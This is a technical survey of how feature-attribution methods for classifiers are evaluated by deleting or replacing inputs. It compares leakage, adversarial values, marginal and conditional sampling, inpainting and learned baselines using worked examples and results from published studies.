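The rule for pixels and channels uses only kept values, but anchor points and phase come from the removed content. Suppose the removed stretch has a level of 1 in one class and 0 in the other. The anchor points are then 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, which reveals the class regardless of the curve between them. Phase can also reveal the class. If both classes contain the same wave, but upside down in one of them, the frequencies have identical strengths and differ only in phase, so replacing the strengths removes nothing that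 separates the classes.

A tester can check for a strict leak by replacing every input in every example and training a verification model on the result. The mask is then the same for every example and no original values are kept, so a replacement computed only from kept values has no data to draw on. If the model beats chance on new examples, the replacement values must contain information about the removed values. In the recording with four readings, the whole-sample mean fails this check and a constant passes it. Running the original classifier on fully replaced inputs is a weaker check, because that classifier may be unable to use information that a model trained on those inputs could use.

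### Drawing values from the true distribution

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps argue in *Hide&Seek* that leakage is impossible if the replacement values follow the true distribution of the removed values given the kept ones. With R for the removed values, the filled input then has the distribution

p(x′) = p(K) p(R | K) = p(x).

Filled inputs are then distributed exactly like real ones, so a model cannot distinguish them, provided the choice of removed inputs is fixed in advance. But an attribution method chooses different inputs to remove for each example, and its choice can depend on the class.

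For example, suppose the inputs are two independent fair coin tosses, A and B, and the class is A. The tester always removes A, and removes B only if B equals A. Because the tosses are independent, the correct conditional draw for any removed bit is a new fair coin toss.

| A (the class) | B | Does the tester remove B? | Filled B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 |
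| 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 or 1, equally likely |

The four rows are equally likely. Before the removal, B carried no information about the class. Afterwards, a model that predicts the opposite of the filled B is always right when the tester kept B and right half the time otherwise. It therefore scores 75%.

The filled inputs are still two independent fair coins, so p(x′) = p(x) holds exactly. The two checks that Rong and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would not reveal the leak either. A model that sees only the mask scores 50%, because B equals A equally often in both classes, and a detector can't tell better than chance whether the tester replaced B. The information comes from the decision to keep B, which the tester makes by comparing B with the class. No replacement computed from the kept values and the mask can bring the accuracy below 75%, because predicting the opposite of B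 works equally well whatever the tester puts in place of the removed values.

This removal rule can arise from an ordinary signed attribution. Suppose both bits are coded as −1 or 1, and a classifier predicts the class from the sign of 2A + B. Its prediction always equals A, so a method that scores inputs by their contribution to the predicted class always gives A a positive score. It gives B a positive score only when B equals A, because otherwise B opposes the prediction. Removing all positively scored inputs therefore follows the rule in the table. This is also a case of the Sign issue that Cai and colleagues described, and realistic replacement values don't fix it.

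Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply the condition that the argument lacks. They call a selection of inputs encoding if knowing that these inputs were selected gives information about the label beyond what their values give. Let E be 1 when a method selects a particular set of inputs and 0 otherwise. The selection is non-encoding if E and the label are independent given the values in the set. In the example with A and B, the selection is the set of kept inputs. Given B = 1, the class is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but if we also know that the tester kept B, the class must be 0, so the selection is encoding.

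If the selection of kept inputs is non-encoding, the mask gives a model no information beyond the kept values. Any replacement computed from the kept values and the mask, including a plain grey patch, therefore leaks nothing. Drawing replacements from the true distribution gives no further protection against leaks.

Encoding can also give a bad attribution a perfect score in ROAR. Puli and colleagues use three fair coins, a, b and c, as inputs. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. An attribution selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never selects c, even though c determines which of the other inputs predicts the label. Once the selected input is removed, the remaining two don't help predict the label, so a retrained model scores 50%, the best possible result for the attribution. The value of a alone predicts the label 70% of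 the time, but also knowing that the attribution selected a raises this to 90%.

Ellinson and colleagues partly acknowledge the difficulty. In their appendix, they discuss knockoffs, artificial inputs that can replace any fixed set of real ones without changing the overall distribution. They note that this guarantee fails when the choice of which inputs to replace depends on the data, but they do not apply this objection to their own argument.

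The experiments in *Hide&Seek* draw each replacement independently from the values that input takes across the dataset, instead of from the true conditional distribution, which is hard to model. One network is trained to select inputs and another to predict the label from them. In each of three artificial datasets, one "switch" input decides which other inputs matter, so it is always important. *Hide&Seek* selected the switch in 100% of examples in the median run, while INVASE and L2X, two older methods that fill gaps with zeros, selected it in only about 51% and 58%. With zeros, the two networks can learn to use a zero in the switch's position to represent one of its two settings, which lets them drop the switch in half of the examples without losing accuracy.

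This is good evidence that trained models exploit removal patterns, but weaker evidence about the choice of replacement value. REAL-X also uses zeros, yet it selected the switch every time because its predictor learned from randomly masked inputs before the selector was trained. The new method also blends each value with the random draw instead of removing it. The predictor receives m times the original value plus (1 − m) times the draw, where m is a weight between 0 and 1. The method counts an input as unimportant if m is below 0.5, so an input with a weight of 0.4 counts as unimportant even though the predictor still receives 40% of its value.

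### Adversarial values

Adversarial replacement uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input calculated to make a classifier fail. The tester perturbs inputs instead of deleting them and checks whether the prediction changes, which avoids choosing a fixed replacement value.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, look for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the prediction when only the inputs in a set S may change:

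minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ = 0 outside S

Here f gives the predicted class. If S holds the inputs the classifier relies on, a small change to them should be enough to change the prediction, while changing only the other inputs should take a larger one. In the worked example with a score of 2a + b = 7, suppose the prediction changes once the score falls below 5. Then a has to fall by just over 1 or b by just over 2, so a matters more. The values of a and b affect the test only through the score. The test can also detect reliance on a black pixel, such as one that would turn a handwritten "2" into a "0" if it were white.

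Finding the smallest perturbation exactly is too slow for a modern network, so Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues search for one by following gradients. A failed or poor search can make an input look less important than it is.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) first replace every pixel by shifting its value one step on the scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that the gradient predicts will hurt the classifier. They then restore the original pixels in order of their attribution scores and record how quickly the probability of the class recovers. They tested 14 attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network. As checks, they added random scores and an edge detector, which should both do worse than real attributions.

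| Test | Random scores came last | Edge detector came second to last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion to black | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Insertion into black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Restoring adversarially changed pixels | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

In the deletion test, random scores did slightly better on average than Grad-CAM, a popular method that scores image regions by the activity of a late network layer. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also reports that tests using deletion, blurring or channel means often fail to distinguish valid attributions from random ones, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

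Passing these checks shows that the adversarial test can recognise uninformative scores. It does not show that the test ranks real attribution methods correctly, and there is a reason to expect a bias. If the tester shifts each input in a set R by a small amount ε in the harmful direction, the classifier's loss (its error measure during training) rises by about

ε Σ |gᵢ|, summed over the inputs i in R,

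where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to input i. The inputs with the largest absolute gradients therefore do the most damage, and ranking inputs by absolute gradient is itself an attribution method. The test favours that method in the same way that the first step of a deletion to zero favours Occlusion-1. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did come first in the experiments by Nieradzik and colleagues, with average scores of 0.562 and 0.544 against 0.496 for the next best method.

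A high score in such a test shows that an attribution identified inputs the classifier is sensitive to, which may differ from the inputs that contributed most to the prediction. In the linear example, shifting a by 0.5 lowers the classifier's score by 1, while the same shift in b lowers it by 0.5, even if a is already zero and contributes nothing.

### Three replacement methods compared

Hsieh, Fang and Wei used adversarial values as replacements in a standard deletion test to compare them with zeros and interpolation. They first create an adversarial copy of the whole input. They add a little noise to the original, then take ten steps that each increase the loss for the true class, keeping every value within a distance ε of the original. To remove an input value, they replace it with the corresponding value from the adversarial copy. They choose ε so that replacing every value lowers the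 original classifier's accuracy to about chance.

They used three datasets each of images, sound and EEG, and removed 5% to 50% of the inputs in both orders. Their main score is the average gap between the accuracy curves for least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first removal:

gap = average of (least-relevant-first accuracy − most-relevant-first accuracy) / (accuracy on intact inputs − accuracy with everything replaced)

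A larger gap is better. The replacement method changed which attribution method came out best.

| Input | Adversarial | Interpolation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound waves | Absolute gradient | Absolute Integrated Gradients | Absolute Integrated Gradients |
| Spectrograms | Absolute SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG channels | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
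| EEG time windows | SmoothGrad-Squared | Absolute gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG frequencies | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

Interpolation and zeros ranked the same attribution method first for four of the six kinds of input, but adversarial replacement always ranked a different one first. Some of these differences are tiny. With adversarial values on images, SmoothGrad-CAM++ scored 0.538 and Grad-CAM 0.533, while scores varied by about 0.1 across datasets and networks. The difference is much larger on spectrograms, where the plain gradient came first with interpolation, at a gap of 0.657, but scored 0.003 with adversarial values, about as low as a random order.

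The methods that scored best on the adversarial test for sound, EEG channels and EEG time windows all use absolute or squared gradients, as expected if the test favours sensitivity. Signed gradients do badly because they rank inputs with strongly negative gradients lowest, although changing those inputs also has a large effect. Images fit this explanation less well, since the gradient scored only 0.362 there even though all the image attributions used absolute values. The absolute-gradient approximation holds for small changes but may be poor for a ten-step attack on a deep image network.

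Hsieh, Fang and Wei also checked whether the two removal orders rank the attribution methods similarly. They counted how often each replacement method gave the highest rank correlation across 48 combinations of dataset, network and kind of input.

| Data | Combinations | Adversarial | Interpolation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sound | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| EEG | 27 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
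| Total | 48 | 30 | 10 | 8 |

Their detailed results for sound give 9, 1 and 2 wins, so the totals should be 31, 9 and 8. Adversarial replacement still wins clearly overall, but on ImageNet interpolation was the most consistent for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for adversarial values. Consistency is also limited as evidence, because a test that favours sensitive inputs in both removal orders will produce consistent results. The researchers warn that interpolation can also produce consistent rankings when it leaves predictive content in place.

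### What a random order can reveal

When inputs are removed in random order, the two removal curves should coincide. Hsieh, Fang and Wei treat a gap between them as a sign that the replacement method is biased. On spectrograms, the gap was 0.088 with interpolation and 0.002 with zeros, which makes interpolation look worse. On EEG time windows, it was 0.006 with interpolation and 0.126 with zeros, which makes zeros look worse. With adversarial values, the gap never exceeded 0.003.

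The gap depends on how far accuracy falls when the tester replaces everything. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on intact inputs, 10% accurate with everything set to zero and 70% accurate with everything interpolated. If the curves differ by 2 percentage points, the gap is 2/80 = 0.025 with zeros but 2/20 = 0.10 with interpolation. A replacement that leaves more content in place can therefore have a larger gap even if the curves are equally far apart.

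The denominator is also hard to define for interpolation. If every pixel is missing, no neighbours remain to average, and an image of any single colour satisfies the averaging equations. When a stretch of time is removed, the three anchor points remain no matter how long it is.

A more basic problem is that a random order cannot reveal most kinds of bias. Reversing a random order produces another random order, so both curves come from the same kind of removal. Replacement values that leak class information or confuse the classifier therefore raise or lower both curves equally, and the expected gap is zero. A gap can still appear if the tester averages over too few random orders or selects the two ends of the ranking by different rules.

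EEG frequencies may be an example of the latter. The tester selects the continuous band with the highest or lowest total score among those that hold a fixed share of the signal's power. If the scores are random but all positive, the highest total tends to come from a wide band with little power at each frequency, and the lowest from a narrow band with a lot. Removing the highest-scoring band first therefore removes a different part of the signal than removing the lowest-scoring band first, even though the scores are random.

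The published figures are also inconsistent with one another. Besides the gap, Hsieh, Fang and Wei report one score for the accuracy lost when removing the most relevant inputs first and another for the accuracy kept when removing the least relevant first. All three scores have the same denominator, and by their formulas the gap must equal the sum of the other two scores minus 1. The table shows the reported gap for a random removal order, followed in brackets by the gap calculated from the other two scores.

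| Input | Adversarial | Interpolation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.022 (0.022) | −0.001 (−0.011) |
| Sound waves | 0.003 (−0.003) | 0.006 (0.000) | 0.003 (−0.004) |
| Spectrograms | 0.001 (0.000) | 0.088 (0.023) | 0.002 (0.000) |
| EEG channels | 0.001 (0.000) | 0.005 (0.001) | 0.046 (−0.004) |
| EEG time windows | 0.003 (−0.009) | 0.006 (−0.007) | 0.126 (−0.019) |
| EEG frequencies | 0.003 (−0.046) | 0.002 (−0.081) | 0.069 (−0.020) |

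The two largest reported gaps, 0.126 and 0.088, shrink to −0.019 and 0.023. This may be because the researchers averaged absolute differences for sound and EEG, so that positive and negative differences did not cancel out. The gaps would then partly measure random variation. But this would not explain the EEG frequencies, where the implied gaps for adversarial values and interpolation are larger than the reported ones. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, these gaps are weak evidence that any of the three methods is less biased than the others.

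### What models learn from altered inputs

Hsieh, Fang and Wei ran every test on the original classifiers and did not train a verification model. Their results therefore cannot show whether a model would learn the class from anchor points, retained phase or adversarial values. Research on training networks with perturbed images provides evidence on this question for adversarial values.

An adversarial value differs from the original by at most ε, so it keeps most of the removed content. The original classifier's accuracy falls to chance when the tester replaces every input value, but only because the researchers chose ε to produce this result. A verification model trained on such inputs could learn to ignore the perturbation and use the remaining content.

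Because the researchers calculate the perturbation from the true label, it can also reveal the class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet classifiers partly on images perturbed in a single gradient step, and found that the networks became more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. They suggest that a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the label, and the network learns to recognise the change. They called this label leaking and recommended calculating the perturbation from the predicted class instead of the true one.

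In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, label leaking disappeared when they used several steps or did not use the true label. These results don't establish that the ten-step method is free of leakage. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking from single-step perturbations even without true labels. Kurakin and colleagues also recalculated the perturbations as the network changed, so any pattern in them kept shifting. In a deletion test, the perturbations come from a fixed original classifier, which gives a verification model a stable pattern to learn.

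*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes experiments much closer to that situation. The researchers perturbed CIFAR-10 training images with a 250-step attack on a trained ResNet-18, then trained new networks on them. A new ResNet-18 trained with the original labels classified 6.25% of clean images correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing. When the researchers changed each label to the class the perturbation imitated, accuracy on clean images rose to 78.98%. Four other network designs reached between 74% and 79%.

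The networks had therefore learned the classes from the perturbations, even though the images still showed their original objects. In another experiment, the researchers left out every cat image and trained a network on the rest with the changed labels. It could still recognise cats in clean photographs, so it must have learned what they look like from perturbations added to other images.

These experiments perturbed whole images towards particular classes, whereas Hsieh, Fang and Wei replace only some of the inputs and push them away from the true class. The size of the leak could therefore be quite different in a deletion test. But the results show that many-step perturbations can carry information that a new network can learn. None of these experiments tests anchor points or retained phase. Testing those would require training a verification model on fully replaced recordings.

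## Can a generated or a learned replacement do better?

Adversarial replacement uses an algorithm to find values that mislead the classifier, but a tester can also use one to find replacements that mislead it as little as possible. The algorithm can draw realistic content from a model of the data, or it can search for a learned baseline, which is a value that the tested classifier treats as uninformative.

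### Marginal and conditional sampling

Let x_K be the values of the kept inputs and r a possible set of values for the removed ones. A tester who samples replacements runs the classifier f on many completed inputs and averages the outputs. Marginal sampling draws r from the values that the removed inputs take across the dataset, regardless of the kept inputs:

F(x_K) = Σ p(r) f(x_K, r), summed over r

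Conditional sampling draws values that fit the kept inputs:

F(x_K) = Σ p(r | x_K) f(x_K, r), summed over r

Like shuffling, marginal sampling can produce impossible combinations such as pregnant men, but conditional sampling cannot. Marginal sampling is easy because the tester can copy values for the removed inputs from a randomly chosen row of the data. Conditional sampling requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another, and errors in that model affect the test.

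Fixed replacement values fit the same scheme. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) treats a fixed value as a distribution with all its probability on one point. Covert and colleagues also show that filling with the mean gives the same result as conditional sampling when the inputs are independent and the model is linear, but neither condition holds for an image classifier.

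### The dispute over the right distribution

Covert and colleagues argue for conditional sampling from the laws of probability. A classifier's output for a complete input estimates the probability of a class c given that input. Its output for a partial input should therefore estimate p(c | x_K), and probability theory leaves only one way to calculate this:

p(c | x_K) = Σ p(c | x_K, r) p(r | x_K), summed over r

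Replacing p(c | x_K, r) with f(x_K, r) gives the formula for conditional sampling. This is provably the only extension of f to partial inputs that is consistent with the distribution of the data. Filling the removed inputs with zeros, for example, is consistent only with an imaginary dataset in which those inputs are always zero.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal sampling on causal grounds. Seeing that one sensor reads 1 tells us something about the sensor beside it, but typing a 1 into a program's first input tells us nothing about the second, because typing the value breaks the link between them. Testing a classifier is also an intervention, since only the numbers fed to the program cause its output, however the real quantities behind them are related. The tester should therefore fix the kept inputs at their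 values and draw the others without regard to those values.

Their example matches the earlier one with two identical sensors. Readings of 0 and 1 are equally common, and the classifier outputs a. If both sensors read 1, the output is 1.

| Inputs removed | Output with marginal sampling | Output with conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Conditional sampling restores *a* exactly from the value of *b*. SHAP-style attributions then give *a* and *b* equal scores of 0.25, although the classifier ignores *b*. With marginal sampling, *a* scores 0.5 and *b* scores 0. A deletion test with conditional sampling also cannot distinguish a correct ranking from a wrong one, because the curve runs 1, 1, 0.5 whether the tester removes *a* or *b* first.

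Marginal sampling gets this example right by feeding the classifier a = 0 with b = 1, a combination that never occurs. That is harmless for a classifier that outputs a, but a neural network may respond arbitrarily to impossible combinations. Lin and colleagues prove that if two models agree on all realistic inputs, conditional sampling gives them the same output for every subset of inputs. Marginal sampling and fixed values guarantee this only if the models also agree on unrealistic inputs. They cite earlier work in which researchers altered models to hide their reliance on sensitive inputs from LIME and SHAP, and a later finding that conditional sampling can expose it.

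The same theorem also shows that no test based on conditional sampling can distinguish a classifier that outputs a from one that outputs b, because the two agree on all realistic inputs. Covert and colleagues concede that their preferred method can make an input look important when the model does not use it, and that someone interested in the model's mechanism may prefer an interventional approach. The two sides are largely answering different questions, since conditional sampling measures what the kept inputs reveal about the output, while marginal sampling measures how the output responds to changes in the inputs. Conditional sampling also does not prevent every leak, because the choice of which inputs to remove can still reveal the class.

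Experiments on tasks with known rules give some support to conditional sampling. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained a small network to recognise correctly nested brackets of two types. It reached 100% accuracy, so it must have learned which brackets belong together. They then removed brackets to calculate how strongly each pair interacts, and checked whether matching brackets got the highest interaction scores. On this check, 1 is perfect and random interaction scores give about 0.5.

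| Method of scoring pairs | Zero | Marginal | Conditional | Other bracket type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.684 | 0.938 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 0.555 | 0.923 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Shapley–Taylor Interaction Index | 0.583 | 0.952 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

Conditional sampling beat marginal sampling every time, but the difference between them was small compared with the difference between either method and replacing inputs with zeros. The best replacement swapped round brackets for square ones and square brackets for round ones, which worked only because the researchers knew the rules of the language. They could also sample from the exact conditional distribution, because the language was small enough to list all its strings.

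The advantage over zeros disappeared on real sentences. For a RoBERTa model that judges whether sentences are grammatical, Group Ablation scored 0.702 with zeros and 0.491 with marginal sampling, which is about chance level. Jumelet and Zuidema did not try conditional sampling on this model. The correct answer was also less certain than for the brackets, because they compared the scores with a standard grammatical analysis that the model may not follow.

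### Language models that restore the deleted word

For text, a masked language model can approximate conditional sampling. BERT, the best-known example, learned to predict hidden words from the words around them. For each hidden word, it assigns a probability to each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary. The attribution method Input Marginalization uses these probabilities to average the classifier's output over possible replacements. A word's score is the log-odds of the original output minus the log-odds of this average.

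Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that this method gives predictable words almost no credit. In one of their examples, a review calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. When "stepping" is hidden, BERT gives it a probability of 0.9793, so the original sentence gets almost all the weight in the average.

A short calculation shows how strong the effect is. Let π be the probability that BERT gives to the original word, and let m be the classifier's average output over all the other words. The drop in output is then

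f(x) − [π f(x) + (1 − π) m] = (1 − π)(f(x) − m).

Since outputs lie between 0 and 1, the drop cannot exceed 1 − π. For "stepping", this limit is 0.021, even if the classifier's decision depends entirely on that word. For "hot" in a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT's probability is 0.9997, so the limit is 0.0003. Log-odds loosen the limit when the classifier is almost certain, but in the examples that Pham and colleagues show, the scores stayed near zero even after they randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer. "Stone" was also predictable, with a probability of 0.9760, because "stepping" was still there, so either word can be restored from the other, as with the two sensors.

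The same study shows that a deletion test can favour an attribution method that uses the same replacement as the test. Pham and colleagues removed up to 20% of the words in each text, either by deleting them or replacing each with BERT's top prediction. They compared Input Marginalization with a simple method that scores each word by how much the output drops when it is deleted. The table gives areas under the curve, so lower is better.

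| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input Marginalization | Simple deletion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Deletes them | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Replaces them using BERT | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | Deletes them | 0.3912 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | Replaces them using BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3328 |

The method that scores best is always the one that removes words in the same way as the test. An earlier study reported that Input Marginalization was better, but it used only the BERT version of the test and left out simple deletion scores. Pham and colleagues found the same reversal on SST-2 when they used another language model, RoBERTa, to supply the words.

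They then retrained classifiers on texts without the top-ranked words. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy was 74.59% for the simple scores and 76.22% for Input Marginalization. This is a small advantage for the simple scores (p = 0.037), since lower accuracy means the deleted words were more useful to the classifier. The other five comparisons, which deleted a larger share of the words or filled the gaps using BERT, showed no significant difference. One significant result in six comparisons is weak evidence that the simple method is better, but there is no sign that realistic replacements improved the scores.

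LIME calculates its scores by removing half of the words on average. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill those gaps, LIME's results improved consistently in the tests with retraining. A sentence often stays readable after losing one word, but losing half of its words breaks the grammar, so the benefit of a realistic replacement may depend on how badly deletion damages the input.

### Inpainting and the missing snow

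For photographs, the equivalent of BERT is an inpainting model, which fills a hole in a picture with invented content. Covert and colleagues describe a single inpainted picture as a one-draw estimate of the conditional average. If the generator is accurate, averaging over many draws gives the conditional average they argue for, whereas the result from one draw also depends on what the generator happened to produce.

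Even a perfect generator can put back the evidence that the tester wanted to remove. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the well-known classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful attribution marks the snow. When the tester removes it, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow, because the rest of the image shows a dog surrounded by traces of snow. The output barely changes, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score. If the tester removes the dog instead, the model may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence that was not there before.

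They also show an example in which one attribution selected scattered pixels and another selected a structured region. A diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step, filled both sets of gaps with much the same content. The pictures looked realistic, but because the fills were so similar, both attributions got the same deletion score and the test could not distinguish the two rankings.

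Interpolation can also restore removed content, but only by extending nearby colours. A generator has learned what usually appears together, so it can restore a whole object from its surroundings. A better generator makes the altered image more realistic, but it also restores predictable evidence more reliably, so progress in image generation does not solve this problem.

### Shifting the image instead of filling gaps

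Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, use a diffusion model in a different way. They do not delete pixels at all. For an image x with attribution map v, the test runs as follows:

1. Subtract the map, scaled to a chosen strength, from the image. This gives x − v.
2. Add a little random noise w.
3. Run a diffusion model on x − v + w to remove the noise, which moves the image back towards realistic ones.
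4. Train a verification model on the results and count the images it misclassifies. An image that it misclassifies at one strength stays in the count at higher strengths.

The diffusion step is meant to keep a verification model from learning the class from the pattern that the subtracted map leaves in the image. When Park and colleagues skipped this step, every attribution method scored worse than a random map. With the step included, scores differed between methods.

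They checked the test on tabular data where they knew which inputs an interpretable model, such as a logistic regression, used. For each test, they correlated the drop in performance with how well the attributions agreed with the known answer. A good test should give a correlation near 1. Eval-X, one of the tests they compared, uses a verification model trained to handle randomly masked inputs.

| Dataset | GOAR | ROAR | Eval-X |
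|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| Heloc | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

In these figures, agreement is the overlap between the top-ranked inputs and the truly important ones. GOAR also had the highest correlation on every other measure except sign agreement on Adult, where its correlation was 0.15 and Eval-X's was 0.75. The negative figures for ROAR mean that attributions closer to the known answer tended to get worse scores.

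However, GOAR may favour gradient methods. Subtracting the gradient from an image is an efficient way to lower a class score, for the same reason that adversarial tests favour sensitive inputs. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best in GOAR. In logistic regression, the gradient points in the direction of the model's weights, so a benchmark that treats the weights as the correct answer would also favour gradient methods.

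Another experiment by Park and colleagues is less persuasive. They created data with 64 inputs, each centred on 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result however much noise they added to the attributions. But any single input identifies the class with about 97% accuracy, and all 64 are equally informative, so no ranking is better than another and a test of rankings should find no difference. Park and colleagues accept that removing individual pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank pixels.

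The diffusion step may also undo some of the removal, because it cannot distinguish the tester's deliberate changes from damage and may restore a subtracted stripe. Park and colleagues also report that the model may fail to remove smooth, large-scale patterns left by the attribution map, which could leave a leak in place. Processing all of CIFAR-10 took three to four minutes on one graphics card, a short time compared with retraining.

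### Choosing the constant with the lowest loss

A learned baseline avoids generating content for each image. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing part of a model's computation with the constant that does the least damage. They study internal parts of language models, but their reasoning applies to inputs too. If f(x; a) is the output after the tester replaces the chosen part with a, the optimal constant is

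a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( f(x; a), f(x) ) ].

L is a loss that measures how far the altered output is from the original, and E is the average over the data. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Replacing input values can lower a model's performance for two reasons. Deletion removes real information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or respond to a combination of values that did not appear in training.

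For example, suppose two classes are equally common and a classifier uses only one input, a, which is 1 in class 1 and 0 in class 0. The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 when a = 1, 0.01 when a = 0, and 0.50 when a = 0.5. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the true class.

| Value of a | Probability given to class 1 | Loss in class 1 | Loss in class 0 | Average loss |
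|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always 0 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both constants remove all the information in a. With 0.5, the classifier gives the two classes roughly equal probabilities, and the loss rises by about 0.7. With 0, it is confidently wrong about every example of class 1, and the loss rises by a further 1.6. Accuracy is 50% with either constant, so it does not reveal the difference.

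The optimal constant equals the mean here, but not in general. If 90% of the examples belong to class 1 and the log-odds of the output are linear in a, the mean of 0.9 makes the classifier overconfident, giving class 1 a probability of about 0.975. A constant of about 0.74 gives 0.90, the true share, and lowers the average loss from 0.39 to 0.33.

Li and Janson prove that no replacement drawn independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. If zeros, the mean or random draws give a higher loss than the optimal constant, the excess must therefore come from spoofing.

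They measured the effect on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimal constant raised the loss 11.1% as much as zeros did, 33.0% as much as the mean did, and 17.7% as much as values from randomly chosen sentences did. By their argument, most of the increase in loss from the usual replacements was spoofing.

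The proof calculates the loss separately for each draw, but marginal sampling usually averages the outputs first, which can give a lower loss than any constant. Suppose the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 whenever a is above 0.5 and 0.01 otherwise. Every constant produces one of these two probabilities, so the lowest possible loss with a constant is 2.31. Averaging the outputs over equal numbers of zeros and ones gives a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. Li and Janson acknowledge that a constant cannot remove spoofing completely when every possible value carries information for the model.

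### Neutral baselines

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues proposed another kind of learned baseline in 2020, an input for which the classifier's output is neutral. They defined the neutral value as the threshold at which a user of the model would change a decision. For a model with two classes, this is often a probability of 0.5.

Many baselines can be equally neutral and still give opposite results. Suppose the classifier with the score 2a + b changes its decision at a score of 5, and the original input is a = 2, b = 3. The baseline a = 1, b = 3 is neutral, since 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. With this baseline, removing a lowers the score by 2 and removing b changes nothing. The baseline a = 2.5, b = 0 is also neutral, but with it, removing a raises the score by 1 and removing b lowers it by 3. Neutrality alone does not determine which input matters, so the tester needs another rule for choosing among neutral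 baselines.

A neutral baseline is also only guaranteed to be neutral when it replaces the whole input. Halfway through a deletion test, the classifier sees a mixture of baseline and original values, and the baseline values in that mixture may be informative.

### Eleven replacements compared

Picard and colleagues require a replacement to remove the information in an input and to keep the altered image close to the training data. They measure removal by how far the classifier's raw class scores shrink. They measure closeness by the distance between the network's features for the altered image and those for the nearest training image.

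They compared 11 replacements, including zeros, the dataset mean and median, each image's own mean, a random colour, two kinds of noise and several ways of shuffling an image's pixels or frequencies. None satisfied both requirements. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. They also gave images made entirely of a replacement to a ResNet-50, which confidently predicted a class for most of them, so an image that looks empty to a person may still affect the network's prediction.

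The ranking of more than 15 attribution methods by deletion tests on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs changed substantially with the replacement. Rankings from insertion tests were more stable on the ResNet-50, though slightly less so on a vision transformer. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how quickly each attribution makes a strange image look normal. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which earlier researchers had proposed to reduce the dependence on the replacement, did not stabilise the ranking.

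Picard and colleagues also try to prove that the best attribution depends on the replacement even for a linear model. They correctly state that with zeros, the best order follows each input's weight times its value. For added random noise between 0 and 1, they state that the best order runs from the largest weight to the smallest, which appears to be a sign error. Such noise raises an input by 0.5 on average, so in the example with the score 2a + b = 7, changing a raises the score to 8 and changing b raises it only to 7.5. If the test rewards low scores, b should therefore come first, although it has the smaller weight. Their general conclusion still holds, because a should come first with zeros and b with noise. But adding noise keeps the original value in the input, so it is a poor example of removal.

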